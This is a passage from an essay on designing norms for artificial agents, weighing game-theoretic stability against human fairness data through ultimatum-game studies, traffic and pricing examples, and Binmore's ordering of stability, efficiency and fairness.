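De Jong and colleagues conclude that their agents can learn to play in a "human" way. The agents found the solution the model predicts, but people typically offer about 40%, and many reject much lower offers. An agent that offered 28% to real people would therefore look stingy. A designer who wanted agents to behave like people would need to compare the agents' offers with human offers as well as with the model's predictions.

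Mercuur, Dignum and Jonker (2019), in *The Value of Values and Norms in Social Simulation*, did compare agents with human data. They used 5,950 ultimatum decisions from five earlier studies and tested several kinds of agent:

- **Money-maximisers** learn from experience, choosing a demand more often if it has earned them more.
- **Agents with values** weigh wealth against fairness, and differ in how much they care about each.
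- **Agents with norms** do what they think others expect. A responder, for example, refuses to let the proposer keep more than the average of the demands it has seen so far.

The table compares their settled behaviour with how people played in the first round.

| Players | Average share the proposer demanded | Offers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| People | 56% | 81% |
| Money-maximisers | 55% | 60% |
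| Agents with values | 56% | 82% |
| Agents with norms | 49% | 50% |

Money-maximisers made demands close to those people make only because other money-maximisers refused far more offers than people do. Agents with norms refused half the offers because about half of all demands are above the average.

The agents with values match people closely, but this is weak evidence that people think as the agents do, because Mercuur and colleagues adjusted two parameters to fit only two results. The parameters were the average and the spread of the agents' preferences, and the results were the average demand and the acceptance rate. Matching how people's behaviour changed over ten rounds was a better test, and the agents with values failed it because they never learn. A mixture in which about 10 of the 32 agents followed norms and the rest followed values stayed within the human range in most rounds,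 but no mixture matched people completely.

Mercuur and colleagues warn that agents with norms can drift away from behaviour we find acceptable, because their norms depend on what they observe. A designer who gives such agents a fair norm at the start can't assume they will keep it.

### Does stability justify a norm?

Someone who wants to justify a norm by its stability might argue as follows:

1. If everyone else follows the norm, no agent gains by departing from it alone.
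2. So each agent has a reason to follow the norm as long as the others do.
3. So the designer has a good reason to choose this norm.

Morales and colleagues claim only the second step when they write that following such a norm "forms a rational choice for the agents". That step is sound if we measure an agent's reasons by its payoffs. The third step doesn't follow, because the designer is deciding what all the agents will do and can't assume that the others already follow the norm.

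Whether a norm is stable also depends on the payoffs the designer chose. In the traffic experiment, a car gets 1 for driving on safely, 0.7 for stopping and 0 for a collision. At a single junction considered on its own, these rewards make "give way to the left" stable, because a car that refuses to give way crashes and gets 0 instead of 0.7. If another designer thought minor collisions mattered little and set the reward for them at 0.75, a car would do better by driving on, whatever the other car did, and "never give way" would be the only stable norm. The better reason for giving way is that collisions hurt people and damage cars, which is true even if the designer sets the rewards badly.

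Even with sensible payoffs, several competing norms can be stable, and some may serve the agents who follow them better than others.

Puelma Touzel (2026), in *The fitness landscape of social norms in social dilemmas*, a preprint from May, describes a game in which this happens. The preprint uses a classification that Bryce Morsky and Erol Akçay published in 2019. On their account, a norm tells an agent both what to do and what to expect of others, and it can meet increasingly strict requirements:

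- A **rational** norm tells the agent to do what is best if others behave as the norm leads it to expect.
- An **empirically validatable** norm is also the best response to what some other rational norm tells people to do.
- A **consistent** norm is the best response to itself, so it still works when everyone follows it.
- An **evolutionarily stable** norm can also resist a small number of agents who follow a different norm.

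"Always drive on, and expect the other driver to stop" is rational in this sense, but it isn't consistent, because two drivers who follow it will crash.

Suppose two drivers meet at a junction. Each gets 3 if both stop and 0 if both drive on. If only one drives on, that driver gets 3.5 and the other gets 1. Each driver sees a red or green signal. Both signals are red 15% of the time, and otherwise one is red and the other green. The norm "stop on red and go on green" is evolutionarily stable and gives each driver 2.36 on average. The opposite norm, "go on red and stop on green", is also evolutionarily stable but gives each driver only 1.91, because both drivers go when both signals are red. In Puelma Touzel's simulations, when both norms are stable, which one takes over depends on how common each is at the start. A designer who accepted any stable norm might therefore end up with the worse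 one.

Stable norms can also harm people who are not players. Suppose two shops use agents to set their prices. Each shop earns $5 a day if both charge a high price and $2 if both charge a low one. If only one charges the low price, it earns $8 that day. Each agent could charge the high price until the other undercuts it, and then charge the low price permanently. Following this norm is an equilibrium if each agent values a dollar tomorrow at least half as much as a dollar today. But the norm is price-fixing, and the payoffs don't include the harm to customers who pay the higher price.

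On the other hand, many norms that people keep would fail the test if the payoffs are money. Giving in a dictator game and contributing to a public good in a game played once are not equilibria, but many people do both. In *Fairness in multi-agent systems*, a survey published in 2008, de Jong and colleagues give the example of two travellers who have lost identical luggage. Each claims an amount up to $100, and the airline pays both of them the lower claim. It then adds $2 for whoever made the lower claim and takes $2 from the other. A traveller can always gain by claiming a dollar less than the other, so in equilibrium both claim the minimum of $2. People usually claim nearly $100 and end up with $90 or more. (The airline, which has to pay them, would prefer the equilibrium.)

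A theorist can make these norms pass the equilibrium test by adding fairness to the payoffs. This is even easier for a designer, because she chooses the agents' preferences. In Shoham and Tennenholtz's version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, she can make cooperation the best choice by giving an agent a bonus of more than 2 points whenever it cooperates. A large enough bonus would also make following a harmful rule the best choice. If she can set the payoffs to suit the norm, passing the test shows only that she has made the norm stable, and she still needs another reason to want the agents to follow it.

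### Does human behaviour justify a norm?

If stability doesn't justify a norm, perhaps designers should copy what people do. De Jong and colleagues recommend using models of human fairness to decide how agents should behave. Their reason is practical. Agents often bargain with people or for them, and may fail to reach agreements if they ignore fairness.

This is a good reason to take account of human behaviour, but it doesn't show that the behaviour is right. People in experiments share money with strangers, but in some cities they also punish those who contribute most. If a designer should copy the sharing because people do it, she should copy this antisocial punishment too. She presumably wouldn't, which means she is already using another standard to decide which behaviour to copy.

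She would also have to decide which people to copy. An agent that offers the international average of about 40% would look stingy in Lamalera and unusually generous among the Machiguenga. Averages can hide disagreement within a society, and a majority may be used to a norm that treats a minority badly.

Asking people what they think is fair is better than copying what they do, but their answers may partly reflect what they are used to, as in Binmore's bargaining experiments in Michigan.

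*Moral Values in Norm Decision Making* (Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues, 2018) presents a method that chooses norms by how far they promote moral values, giving more weight to the values a society prefers. Several of the researchers had also designed the program for evolving stable norms. The method at least addresses whether a norm is good, but the norms it selects are only as good as the values and preferences the designer puts in, and a society can prefer the wrong values.

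Experiments are still useful once a designer has decided what matters. If she thinks it is bad for people to feel cheated, for example, data on refusals can help her predict when they will. Her reason for adopting a norm comes from her view about which results are good, and the experiments help her predict whether the norm is likely to produce them.

### Stability as a minimum requirement

The best argument for using equilibrium is the more modest one that a norm nobody keeps does no good, however fair it would be if people kept it. Stability would then be necessary for a good norm, but not sufficient.

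Binmore takes roughly this view in *Natural Justice* (2005). He thinks a society's norms must first be stable, then efficient, and only then fair. A norm is efficient if it can't be changed to make someone better off without making someone else worse off. Fairness helps people choose among the norms that are both stable and efficient.

We can apply this order to three of the norms that the folk theorem allows in the standard public goods game, repeated with no known last round. If players give a token in the next round 0.8 times the weight of a token now, all three are stable:

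| Norm | What players earn per round | Stable | Efficient | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four give 5 tokens | 23 each | Yes | No | Yes |
| Three give 20, one is exempt | 24 each, and 44 for the exempt player | Yes | Yes | No |
| All four give 20 tokens | 32 each | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Efficiency rules out giving 5 tokens, because everyone would earn more if they all gave 20. It doesn't rule out the exemption, because the exempt player would lose by giving it up. Only fairness rules out the exemption, assuming the players don't differ in a relevant way, such as one of them being in need. In this example Binmore's order leads to the best norm, but stability doesn't help to choose it.

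A norm also does not always need to be stable. If one company owns all the robots in a warehouse, it can program them to obey a norm that would be unstable among independent agents. When agents have different owners, a norm may still do some good even if only some agents follow it. For example, many drivers break speed limits, but the limits can still slow traffic down.

A good norm that fails the equilibrium test may just need better enforcement. In Shoham and Tennenholtz's version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a defector gains 2 points by cheating a cooperator. A penalty of 10 points would deter cheating if the authority caught more than a fifth of defectors. The designer has a reason to give up the norm if enforcing it would take more resources than the norm is worth. The norm's instability under the current payoffs doesn't show this, because she may be able to change those payoffs easily.

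An equilibrium calculation also assumes that agents respond to their payoffs, which language models don't always do. Even if a norm is an equilibrium in theory, a designer who uses language models has to test whether they follow it.

Binmore's view is right about open systems, in which agents pursue their own payoffs and nobody can make them comply. In such systems, a designer should check that a norm is stable before relying on it. If it isn't, she should try to make it stable before settling for a worse norm.

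### Three norms for dividing ten dollars

Suppose a designer is choosing a norm for agents that divide $10 in whole dollars in the ultimatum game. She is considering the smallest offer, an offer of 30% and an equal split. For each norm, she also has to specify what the responder should do, because a norm that only covers offers can't be tested for equilibrium.

| Norm | Nash equilibrium | Subgame-perfect | Efficient if everyone follows it |
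|---|---|---|---|
| Offer $1, accept any positive offer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Offer $3, refuse anything less | Yes | No | Yes |
| Offer $5, refuse anything less | Yes | No | Yes |

These results assume that payoffs are money. All three norms are efficient because the players share the full $10. Only subgame perfection distinguishes between them, and it selects the smallest offer because the other two norms rely on refusals that would cost the responder money.

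The comparison changes if the responders are people. Fehr and Schmidt's model gives a rough idea of how many would accept each offer. They assumed that 30% of people have an *α* of 0, 30% have 0.5, 30% have 1 and 10% have 4. These groups refuse offers below 0%, 25%, 33% and 44% respectively, so we get:

| Offer | People who accept | Proposer's average earnings | Average total for both players |
|---|---|---|---|
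| $1 | 30% | $2.70 | $3 |
| $3 | 60% | $4.20 | $6 |
| $5 | 100% | $5.00 | $10 |

The smallest offer is now the worst of the three for both players, because most people refuse it and then neither player gets anything. The equal split is best for both. These figures come from assumed preferences, and real acceptance rates vary. Low offers would do much better among the Machiguenga, who accepted nearly all of them.

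The equal split isn't quite stable with these responders either. An agent designed only to maximize its earnings would earn more by offering $4, which 90% of people would accept, for an average of $5.40. A designer who wants her agents to offer half therefore has to build in that behavior rather than expect them to learn it from their earnings.

If all the players are artificial agents, their designers can make responders accept whatever the norm prescribes, so nobody loses money through refusals. The important question is then how the money is divided between the agents' owners. If agents take each role equally often, every owner gets an average of $5 per game under any of the three norms, so the choice of norm hardly matters. If one company's agents always make the offers, the smallest-offer norm gives that company 90% of the money. That norm is equally stable in both cases but much harder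 to defend in the second.

When people take part, a designer needs to know what offers they will accept, but an offer isn't fair just because they accept it. De Jong and colleagues' agents learned to offer barely enough to avoid a refusal. An agent that did this to people would take as much as they would tolerate, and would take more from anyone willing to accept less.

Agents could also change what people accept. If people judged offers against the average of those they had seen, as Mercuur and colleagues' agents with norms do, a large number of stingy agents would gradually lower people's expectations. Mercuur and colleagues found that real responders don't follow this rule closely, but the Michigan experiments suggest that people can come to see a familiar division as fair. A designer who tested her agents again after a few years might find that people accepted lower offers, partly because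 her agents had made such offers common.
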